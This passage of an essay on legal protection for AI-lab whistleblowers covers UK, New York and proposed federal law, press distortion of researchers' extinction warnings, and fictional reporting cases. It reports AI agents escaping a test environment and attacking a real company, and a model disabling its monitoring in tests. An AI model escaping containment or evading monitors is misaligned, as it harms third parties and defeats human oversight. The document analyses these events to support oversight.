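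### The United Kingdom, New York and Illinois

British law gives broader protection than California's to warnings about dangers that break no rule. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that the information she reports shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, and that reporting it is in the public interest. She doesn't have to work on safety, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. This matters especially to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

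A worker can tell her employer, or an official on a government list whose remit covers the subject. Members of Parliament are on the list for many subjects. The Act also protects wider disclosures, including some to journalists, but on stricter conditions. Usually, she must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have already told her employer or a listed official, unless she has good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence. Going to that recipient must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious problem. An agreement not to make a protected disclosure has no legal force.

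Most US state laws protect only reports of violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues. New York's general whistleblower law is an exception because it also covers a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Employees can report to legislators as well as to agencies, but they must first make a good-faith effort to tell their employer unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen say that it is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. These stricter duties should give employees more violations that they can report.

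Congress may replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, a package of federal AI bills would federalise them. By its own terms, California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If that happened without a federal replacement, California's safety staff might lose their special protection, and other employees would have fewer violations to report. Trahan's later plan to override only weaker state laws would reduce this risk.

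### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to employers generally, so it would protect someone at OpenAI and also someone at a bank or hospital that used a dangerous AI system.

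The bill would protect reports of three kinds of problem: violations of federal law in the development or use of AI; failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security; and security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. In each case the whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief, and the bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

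Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to explain why this matters. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. SB 53 might have, if she worked on safety in California and could show that a catastrophe was foreseeable. Under the federal bill, she could have pointed to the specific danger and the company's failure to deal with it, wherever in the country she worked.

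A researcher could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the problem. If her employer punished her, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

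No contract could waive these rights, including one that required private arbitration first. A company therefore could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to keep a former employee from telling Congress about a danger. But the bill would not stop the company from using such an agreement to keep her from publishing an opinion essay, because the ban on waivers protects only the rights that the bill creates.

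Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It was still pending on 5 November. In mid-September, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a similar request by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried about the effect on search engines and medical software. That objection is harder to make against Grassley's bill, which puts no requirements on the technology.

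In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons opened a second route into law by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Lawmakers were still negotiating its contents at the start of December. If they leave the protections out and the separate bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, someone will have to reintroduce that bill. Coons and two other Democratic sponsors will then be in the Senate majority, which may help.

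Some of the bill's supporters see gaps in it. Bullock and Arnold note that it probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. METR would presumably count as a watchdog group, so a researcher who consulted it to avoid a mistake before going to an official would be unprotected at that stage. Legal 500 adds that the bill offers no financial rewards. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but think it does not yet deal with all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet.

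Trade secret law may pose a further problem. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. Suppose a researcher gave a regulator a secret model design to show that it was dangerous, but nobody had broken the law. Her company could argue that the immunity didn't apply, so revealing the design was unlawful and the bill didn't protect her. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could prevent it by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

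### The case against broad protection

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to limit protection. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, accept that a law without limits could let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to competitors without penalty. If the law protected every disclosure that mentioned safety, an engineer could publish a secret training method along with a complaint about its risks, and her employer would have no remedy.

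Some secrets are also dangerous in themselves. Telling a journalist how a model escaped its monitoring might help other people make their models do the same. A newspaper may leave out the dangerous details, but it may not recognise all of them, and its computers are probably easier to break into than a government's secure system.

Another drawback of legal protection is that it can encourage unfounded claims. A standard of reasonable belief protects people who turn out to be wrong, because otherwise few would risk their jobs to report a danger. But an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first, and her company would then have to justify the dismissal to a demanding standard. This could be a particular problem on safety teams, whose members report dangers every week, because almost anyone dismissed could claim that a recent warning was the reason.

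These are good arguments against protecting every disclosure to everyone, but much weaker ones against protecting confidential reports to officials, who have no competing product to build and can keep dangerous details secret. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a competitor can't get a copy by asking the state. Bullock and Arnold add that an anti-retaliation law burdens an honest company very little, since it doesn't delay any product or require any paperwork. Unfounded claims are a real burden, but courts already deal with them in other industries, and an employee who invents a danger has no reasonable belief to rely on.

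I think the law should let employees report a broad range of dangers, but only to a narrow set of recipients, with a few additions to the usual list. Independent evaluators are the best candidates. California passed a law in September 2026 setting up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Legislators could use such certification to protect confidential talks with certified evaluators without protecting talks with anyone who claims to work on safety.

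Warnings to the press are a harder case. The European approach seems about right, since it gives officials a chance to act but doesn't let them suppress a warning indefinitely. American legislators could copy it, perhaps with a much shorter deadline when a launch is close.

### Protection by recipient and concern

These laws protect general forecasts least. A forecaster who reveals no secrets and has signed no non-disparagement agreement breaks no contract, but her employer may still be able to dismiss her for what she says. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. California forbids employers to punish political activity, which might include campaigning for a new AI law, but it would be risky for a researcher to rely on that to protect a resignation-style thread about her own company.

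The law may protect a researcher's forecast if she can tie it to a particular model. "This model disabled its monitoring in two tests, and we plan to release it on Friday" probably describes a specific danger, while "AI will escape human control" does not. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before using any internal or external channel, and note that many lawyers offer free consultations. A lawyer can help her word the warning so that the law protects it.

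The table covers a researcher employed in California and shows where British or EU law would protect her more if it governed her job.

| Recipient | Breach | Specific danger | General forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company: a manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem | Protected for all employees | Protected for safety staff if the risk is catastrophic; UK law covers any worker and smaller dangers | Probably unprotected |
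| An independent safety organisation | Unprotected; UK law may protect it on strict conditions | Unprotected; UK law may protect it on strict conditions | Unprotected |
| A regulator or government safety institute | Protected for all employees who tell a state or federal agency | Protected for safety staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably unprotected |
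| A legislature | Protected for testimony to an official inquiry; less clear for a private letter | Unclear for Congress, which the federal bill would add; no special protection for telling state legislators | Probably unprotected, even under the federal bill |
| The public, directly or through the press | Unprotected; EU and UK law protect it on conditions | Unprotected; UK law protects it on conditions, and EU law does if the danger also infringes EU rules | Unprotected, though it breaks no confidence if it contains no secrets |

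## What press coverage does to a warning

Press coverage can bring a warning to more people, but it can also distort what the person said. Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that one week was too short to find out whether her company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the newspaper then tells a million readers that the model can do this, it has amplified her warning but also distorted it, because her complaint was that nobody knew.

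Distortion can make a warning milder as well as more alarming. MPR News (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026) and The Times of Israel (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development*, 2026) both ran a restrained Associated Press (AP) story about Jacob Coxon. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The AP wrote that "some" of them believe it "could threaten human life".

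### Two warnings and their headlines

In his most quoted post, in September 2026, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that this was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up post, he said that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints both men's posts almost in full, so readers can easily compare them with the headlines.

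Coxon reported what other people believed and gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability and a period, made clear that the estimate was his own, and limited it to future systems. A headline has room for perhaps a dozen words, so editors had to leave something out.

Headlines about Coxon's post often left out that he was describing a belief held by insiders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) turned it into his own prediction. He probably shares the belief, but the post was newsworthy because insiders held it, a claim other insiders could confirm or deny. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* shows that a headline could keep this attribution.

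Most headlines included Hubinger's number, but they often left out the words qualifying it. The examples in the table come from Fox Business (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*), CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*), Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*), the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*) and the Greek site Insider.gr.

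| Outlet | Main claim in the headline | Kept | Dropped or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *On Coxon* | | | |
| Hindustan Times | "AI could kill us all by end of decade" | "Could"; the date | The builders' belief became his own |
| LBC | "AI could wipe out human race 'by the end of the decade'" | "Could"; the date | The builders' belief became his own |
| IBTimes Australia | "AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030" | The builders; "could"; the date | "Believe" became "fear" |
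| The Times of Israel | "warning about dangers of AI development" | That he gave a warning | Extinction; the date; the builders |
| *On Hubinger* | | | |
| McGreevy | "AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans' within next decade" | The number; the period | "Personally" |
| CBS News | "more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" | The number | "Personally"; the period |
| Tom's Hardware | "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' in the next 10 years" | The number; the period | "Personally" |
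| TRT Haber | The chance that AI could kill all humans is over 10% (in Turkish) | The number | The speaker; the period |
| Insider.gr | "AI will kill all humans" (in Greek) | Only the subject | "Could" became "will"; the number; the period |

Insider.gr's headline is the worst of these, because it puts quotation marks around something neither man said. The article itself includes "could". Omitting "could" from McGreevy's headline doesn't change its meaning, because a 10% chance already implies that the event may not happen.

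None of the five headlines about Hubinger mentions that he thinks today's models pose a low risk, so a reader could easily conclude that he was talking about current chatbots. Some of the articles corrected this impression, but only for people who read past the headline. Fox Business also gave its article a different title for browsers and search engines, in which a "Senior Anthropic official admits" the risk. The word "admits" presents his own estimate as a fact that Anthropic had been hiding.

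The four headlines about Coxon also leave out what he wanted done, such as pacing agreements between companies. IBTimes Australia observes that the sentence about extinction was the one that spread.

Editors have a commercial reason to choose such a sentence. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 headline variants that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The effect is small, and most of Upworthy's stories were not about AI. But even without this study, it would be clear why an editor would choose "could kill us all" over "pacing agreements".

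### "Whistleblower" and other labels

The day after Coxon resigned, Axios called him an "Anthropic whistleblower" in a headline. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeated the label, citing Axios's interview, and The Korea Times was still using it in October. Coxon rejects the label. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

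Calling Coxon a whistleblower may lead readers to assume that he saw a secret test result and to give his forecast too much weight. When no document appears, they may decide that he misled them, though he never claimed to have one. The label could also make another employee think, wrongly, that the law protects what he did.

Other labels make a warning easier to dismiss. The word "doomsayer" in The Information's headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* suggests a man who predicts disaster by habit. Coxon accepted the similar word "doomer", but only if it means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". Without the "if" clause, the statement predicts death whatever people do, which gives them no reason to act.

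Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling AI software "rogue" treats it as a person, which makes for good clickbait but obscures important issues. CBS News, for example, wrote that a model "went rogue" in the July attack on Hugging Face. A reader who pictures a rebellious machine is less likely to ask why OpenAI's monitoring was so poor. Moody still takes the attacks seriously, and his article also discusses researchers' calls for a slowdown.

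### Balance between unequal sides

Journalists usually try to give both sides of a dispute, which can mislead readers when one side has far more evidence or expert support. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

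Fair coverage of AI extinction risk is harder to define, because experts have reached no similar agreement. Someone who puts the chance at 5%, as the typical machine-learning researcher did in the 2022 survey, thinks catastrophe is unlikely but far too likely to ignore. A story about a fight between "accelerationists" and "doomers" leaves out this view, even though it may be closer to the middle of the field than either side's.

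The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a section to the optimists' argument that people have usually fixed dangerous technologies as problems emerged. It names and quotes David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on AI risk and wants to stop AI now, but it doesn't name any optimists, so readers can't tell how many there are or what they know about AI.

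Balanced coverage can also hide a speaker's interests. Hindustan Times sets Coxon against Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Huang may be right, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies if they slowed down. Readers need to know that, and also that Coxon owned shares in OpenAI.

### Copies of copies

Some outlets quoted Coxon's and Hubinger's posts from other outlets, which adds another chance of dropping a word, even though anyone could read the originals for free. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* credits a quotation from Hubinger to TechCrunch, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* takes a line of Coxon's from The Indian Express.

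The Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* appears to be a BBC report. In its opening sentence, Hubinger warns that "there is" a greater than 10% chance of extinction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes the BBC's opening with the words "he believes" before the number. The BBC may have edited its story between the two copies, but either way, MyJoyOnline's readers saw Hubinger's opinion presented as something closer to a fact.

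Copying can also combine two claims into a new one. A summary above the L.A. Times article reports that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" estimate a greater than 10% chance of extinction "this decade". The article itself correctly gives the figure as Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The summary seems to have combined his number with Coxon's deadline. Neither of them had made the resulting claim, which fits the same probability into about a third of the time. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, makes the same mistake.

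Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that the estimate applied if there was no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, a condition that appears in neither of Hubinger's two posts. LBC quoted Coxon as writing that OpenAI "has not internalised the civilisational stakes", but he had written that "many" people there had not "deeply" internalised them, a much less sweeping accusation.

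Press coverage can even change the apparent order of events. Mint listed Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic among those announced in the week of Coxon's posts, which made it look like a response to the posts. According to Hindustan Times, Benton had already left in late August to join METR.

Some outlets restored context that others had dropped. EURweb and Financial Express explained that the 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate, not Anthropic's. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) embedded the original English posts, including the follow-up about present models, so that readers could check the translation. But attempts to reassure readers can introduce mistakes. Financial Express wrote that Anthropic's experiments "do not show that today's AI systems can escape into the real world", although OpenAI's agents had done so in July.

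Repetition also makes one report look like several. Someone who saw the AP story on both MPR News and The Times of Israel might think two newsrooms had confirmed it. The AP wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, apparently counting views as people.

### The same changes in 2023

Headline writers treated an earlier, much more carefully worded warning similarly. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and many others signed it. The statement was a recommendation and included no date or probability.

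The *Guardian* kept the recommendation in its headline, "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts". The BBC used "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and the *New York Times* used "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Those two headlines fairly describe the signatories' fear but leave out their recommendation, even though the whole statement was only one sentence long.

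Earlier that month, the *New York Times* had reported Hinton's departure from Google. He complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, and wrote, "Google has acted very responsibly." The article had not said this outright, but when someone leaves a company and warns of danger, readers naturally assume that the company is to blame. Anyone who resigns over the direction of the whole field should say in the first sentence whether she is also accusing her employer.

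### What researchers have measured

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the release, gave more attention to experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. This doesn't show that journalists exaggerated, because experts were giving more warnings in those months and accurate coverage would also have become more alarming.

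To measure distortion in health news, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. When a press release exaggerated what the research showed about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get into the news.

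This suggests that sources can prevent a good deal of distortion by wording their own statements carefully, though it was not an experiment and a resignation thread differs from a press release. Hubinger put his reassurance about present models in a second post, so anyone who shared only the first omitted the reassurance. He could have written, "Today's models pose little risk, but I personally put the chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036 at over 10%." An editor could still cut the reassurance from that sentence, but would have to do so deliberately.

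*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a different worry, that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then measured their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

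This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the participants only read some headlines and then answered questions, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. They also measured the public's concerns, not legislators'. Legislators have limited time for hearings and could still spend it on extinction at the expense of discrimination.

Polls are even less informative about the effects of coverage. Voters who said in the November 2026 exit poll that AI mattered to their choice may have read about Coxon, but many had also used AI at work or worried about their electricity bills. The L.A. Times wrote in September, without citing a poll, that anxiety about AI had reached "new highs" that week. To find out whether Coxon's posts made people more anxious, researchers would have to question the same people before and after the posts, and compare those who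 had seen the coverage with similar people who hadn't.

### Does alarm do more harm than good?

Critics of alarming coverage worry that it makes people fatalistic, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone in a few years may see no point in acting. Experiments in other fields give this worry limited support. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, mostly in studies of health. Frightening messages had a modest effect in the intended direction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger.

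An ordinary reader can't align a superintelligence the way a smoker can quit smoking. Fatalism is therefore a more plausible response to AI warnings than in most of the situations researchers have studied, and headlines that leave out a warning's proposals probably make it worse. Someone who read Coxon's whole thread at least learned that he was optimistic about coordination between companies.

Critics also suspect hype. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, who was "shocked" by the warnings but thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sell shares to the public. The L.A. Times reports that some cynics suspect large companies of inviting regulation to keep out new competitors.

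An alarming warning can also make people trust the speaker less if the danger does not arrive on schedule. According to IBTimes Australia, Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. If they obviously aren't, his critics will remember the date and may forget that he said "could". He was more careful on CNN, where he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction."

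Defenders of alarm reply that people ignored quieter warnings. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that rated two catastrophic risks from its models as low, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". Hindustan Times describes Coxon as drawing attention to worrying developments that had not captured the world's attention on their own.

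The defenders are probably right that a warning has to be blunt to reach the public, but a blunt warning doesn't have to be vague or exaggerated. Hubinger's first post was very blunt, with an exclamation mark and the words "kill all humans", but it also included a number, a time frame and an admission that his employer had no plan. MyJoyOnline reported that the post had 9.6 million views.

### What a source can control

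A researcher who goes to the press can write an opinion essay, give an interview, leak information anonymously or publish a statement herself. Each option gives her control over different things.

| Form | What she controls | What others control | If the coverage is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion essay | The argument and its order | The headline, the date and often the length | She can ask for a correction under her own name |
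| Interview | What she says and, if agreed beforehand, whether the journalist may name her | Which sentences appear, and beside whom | She can publish a correction, and a recording helps |
| Leak | Which documents or facts she hands over | Almost everything else | She can't correct it publicly without revealing herself |
| Self-published post | Every word, and when it appears | Which part other people repeat | She can correct it at once, but may not reach the same readers |

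An opinion essay suits an argument with several steps, because an editor is unlikely to print the conclusion without the reasons for it. Newspapers generally write the headlines, so a researcher should ask to see the headline before publication. Editors may also take days or weeks to publish an essay, which could be too late for a warning about a launch next week.

A good journalist can ask questions that make a warning more accurate. Coxon's interviews with Axios and *WIRED* narrowed his accusation against Anthropic, and CNN got him to distinguish today's models from future ones. But the journalist chooses which answers to print, so the researcher should put a condition in the same sentence as the claim it limits. Live television reduces this problem, though other outlets can still take a single sentence from the broadcast. Before she starts talking, she and the journalist should also agree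 on whether she can be quoted or named.

A leak can give a journalist the strongest evidence. The *New York Times* could report that OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring because its reporters saw the messages. But a source who leaks has the least control over the coverage. If the reporter misunderstands a test result, she can explain it to him privately but can't contradict the article publicly. Readers also can't judge her expertise or motives. Leaking is also the riskiest choice under American law.

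A self-published post avoids the first round of editing, but no editor catches unclear sentences. On X, each post in a thread can spread without the others. Coxon's thread had seven posts, and the one about extinction did not include the proposals for slowing down. A single page with a title Coxon chose would have been harder to break up, although fewer people might have read it.

A researcher can also combine these forms. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted his thread, so a journalist could question him first. She could do the same but publish a full statement at the same time as the story, one that opens with her probability, conditions and request. Before the interview, she could write the headline she would most hate to see and check whether anything she plans to say would justify it.

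## The ethical tests applied to three concerns

Hannah, Victor and Ruth are fictional researchers who illustrate the three kinds of concern. They all work in California for large frontier developers. Hannah has found that her company skipped a test it had promised to run. Victor thinks his company is monitoring its tests too lightly, though it has broken no rule. Ruth thinks the race to build more powerful AI will probably end in catastrophe.

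To decide whom to tell, each of them can ask how serious the harm is, who can verify it, who can stop it, how long there is to act, how little they need to disclose, and what legal protection they have. Much depends on the recipient:

| Recipient | Power to stop the harm | Expertise | Speed | Confidentiality | Legal protection for a California employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Can change a test or a launch itself | High, and it holds the records | Hours if managers agree; otherwise a month or more | Good for secrets; poor for the employee's identity on a small team | Good for breaches; for other dangers, only safety staff facing a catastrophic risk |
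| An independent safety organisation | None; it can advise | High | Days | Good, if its staff agree to keep the conversation private | None |
| A regulator or government safety institute | Regulators can investigate and penalise; institutes can't | High at the institutes; uneven at regulators | Weeks to months | Good | Similar to the company's, if the body is on the statute's list |
| A legislature | Can change the law, but rarely stops one launch | Low, apart from some staff | Months to years | Good in a private briefing; none at a public hearing | Partial |
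| The public, directly or through the press | Pressure only | Mixed | Hours to days | None for what the press prints | None for confidential information |

The company ranks highest on power, expertise and speed, which is the main reason to raise concerns there first. But a manager who doesn't want to delay a launch may not use these advantages. Regulators' expertise may improve. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that California's Attorney General was hiring an AI expert, because the office needs someone who can test whether a report about a dangerous model is true.

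### Hannah: a skipped test

Hannah maintains her company's database of test results. Under the company's published framework, outside biologists are to test every model before release to find out whether it could help a beginner make a pathogen. The newest model has been on sale for three weeks, and the database contains no results from such a test.

A missing test doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and the model may be harmless. But the company put the test in its framework because it thought a model that failed could help someone kill many people, so the company can't easily call the omission trivial. An official who knows no biology could confirm that the test is missing just by comparing the framework with the database.

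The company can stop the harm most easily, by running the test now and blocking the model's answers to advanced biology questions until the results arrive. The Attorney General could sue, but that would take much longer. Hannah has no launch date to beat, but customers are already using the model, so she shouldn't let the matter go unresolved for months. She needs to disclose very little. The framework is public, and a list of the tests in the model's file would show which one is missing, so nobody outside the company needs to see the test questions.

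She is well protected, even though she isn't on the safety staff, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks California law. But LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is very little for such a company. Her stronger remedy would be to sue for damages and ask a judge to order the company to stop retaliating.

Hannah should first write to the manager who approved the release and ask whether the test took place somewhere else. Two working days is long enough to answer that. If it didn't take place, she could give the company two weeks to run it. She should go to the Attorney General if the manager won't answer, if the company refuses to run the test, or if it hasn't run the test after two weeks and has no good reason for the delay. She should say at the start that her report concerns SB 53, because the state's whistleblower hotline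 refers callers to whichever authority seems appropriate.

If the company runs the test late and the model passes, the danger that justified going outside the company is mostly gone. The breach still happened, but Hannah could reasonably drop the matter. She would have a reason to continue if the company had publicly claimed to have finished all its tests before release and wouldn't correct the claim. The false claim may be a separate violation, and customers would still be relying on it.

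Some facts would change the order. If Hannah found that somebody had removed the test from the release checklist after she asked about it, she should go straight to the Attorney General. If she were a contractor, she would lose most of her protection and should see a lawyer before writing to anyone. She should also check that her employer counts as a large frontier developer. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI could identify as publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. At a smaller company, skipping the test might break a promise without breaking the law, and her position would be closer to Victor's.

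### Victor: a launch in 21 days

It is Monday 1 March 2027, and Victor's company plans to launch an AI model on 22 March. Victor runs tests in which AI agents try to break into simulated computer networks. Until last week, a monitoring system checked every run. His manager has cut this to one run in ten so that the tests finish before the launch. Neither the company's framework nor any law specifies how much monitoring the tests need.

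The harm could be serious, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked a real company. It could also happen before the launch, because an agent could escape on any day that the tests are running. If an agent misbehaves in a run that nobody checks, the people who approve the launch won't know.

Whether one run in ten is enough is a technical question. Victor can ask a colleague on the monitoring team, or ask METR in general terms without describing his company's system. An official would probably need similar help.

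Victor's manager could restore full monitoring this afternoon, and the board could delay the launch. Outside the company, few recipients both have the power to act and are ones the law protects him for telling. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The EU AI Office can demand documents and restrict a model sold in Europe, but it isn't on SB 53's list of recipients. Victor could report to the Office anonymously, after asking a lawyer whether to tell the Attorney General as well.

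If repeating the unmonitored tests would take a week, the last useful day for a decision is 15 March. Victor needs to disclose only the share of runs that the system checked before and after the change, the date, and the reason his manager gave. He should leave out how the monitor works, because someone could use that to evade it.

Victor's legal protection is weaker than Hannah's. He is on the safety staff, but the danger he reports must also be catastrophic. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would seem to fall short, as would hundreds of deaths that did not come from a single incident. If Victor can meet this standard and his company punishes him, a judge can order it to stop, and the order stays in force while the company appeals, according to the statute's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. The pending federal whistleblower bill would help him more, because its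 standard is a "substantial and specific" danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read this as requiring a catastrophe.

The researcher should also keep a dated record. Tomek Korbak had spent months warning colleagues at OpenAI that they were losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for these warnings, which the company denies.

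### One recipient at a time, or several at once

Victor could treat the last-resort condition as a queue, and wait for each recipient to finish before he tries the next:

- On 1 March, he tells his manager, who promises to think about it.
- On 8 March, he has heard nothing, so he uses the company's anonymous channel.
- On 22 March, the company launches the model.
- On 8 April, the company owes him its first monthly update. He finds it inadequate and reports to the EU AI Office.
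- On 8 July, the Office's normal limit for telling him what it has done runs out. In an exceptional case, it has until 8 October.

By July, the tests would have been over for more than three months. The directors might not have heard in time either, because the company only has to pass on reports once a quarter and could have waited until 31 March.

Reporting first to the company and then to an outside authority works only if there is enough time for the company to answer, the authority to act, and the repair to be made. Victor has 21 days, and the repair takes seven, which leaves 14 for the company and the authority. According to Pingen, the AI Office allows itself 14 working days just to say whether a matter falls within its powers. If Victor reported to the AI Office on 1 March, that limit would run out on 19 March, 18 days later. The repair would bring the total to 25 days, so on these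 figures he would be too late even if he gave his company no time to answer.

These limits are maximums, and an official who recognised the danger could call the company the next day. But Victor can't plan on that.

Alternatively, Victor could agree a deadline with his manager. On 1 March, he could ask in writing for full monitoring, a pause in the riskiest tests, or an explanation of why checking one run in ten is enough, and they could agree that the manager will answer by the end of 3 March. That gives the manager time to check with colleagues. But the manager could then ask for another two days, and then another two, so Victor should decide beforehand to extend the deadline only once, and only if the system checks every run in the meantime.

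He could instead report to the board and a regulator at the same time. This would be faster, but if the regulator's questions arrived while the directors were still deciding, the company's lawyers might take over and everyone might become less candid. Managers could also guess who had reported the cut in monitoring.

A combination of the two seems best. Victor should give his manager until 3 March, then write to the board's safety committee and the regulator on the same day. Waiting two days would move the AI Office's 14-day limit to 23 March, the day after the launch. But even the earlier limit would not leave a week to repeat the tests before the launch, and the manager might fix the problem in an afternoon, so the wait is worthwhile. The report to the Office is worth sending even if it comes too late for this launch, since the company may monitor its next model in the same way.

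He doesn't have to tell the directors about the regulator. If he presents the outside report as a threat, they may spend the meeting discussing the threat instead of the monitoring.

Parallel reporting makes sense when waiting for the company's answer would leave too little time for others to act. Hannah's two-week wait doesn't create that problem, because the Attorney General can do as much in week three as in week one. The wait still has a downside, since customers are using the model in the meantime.

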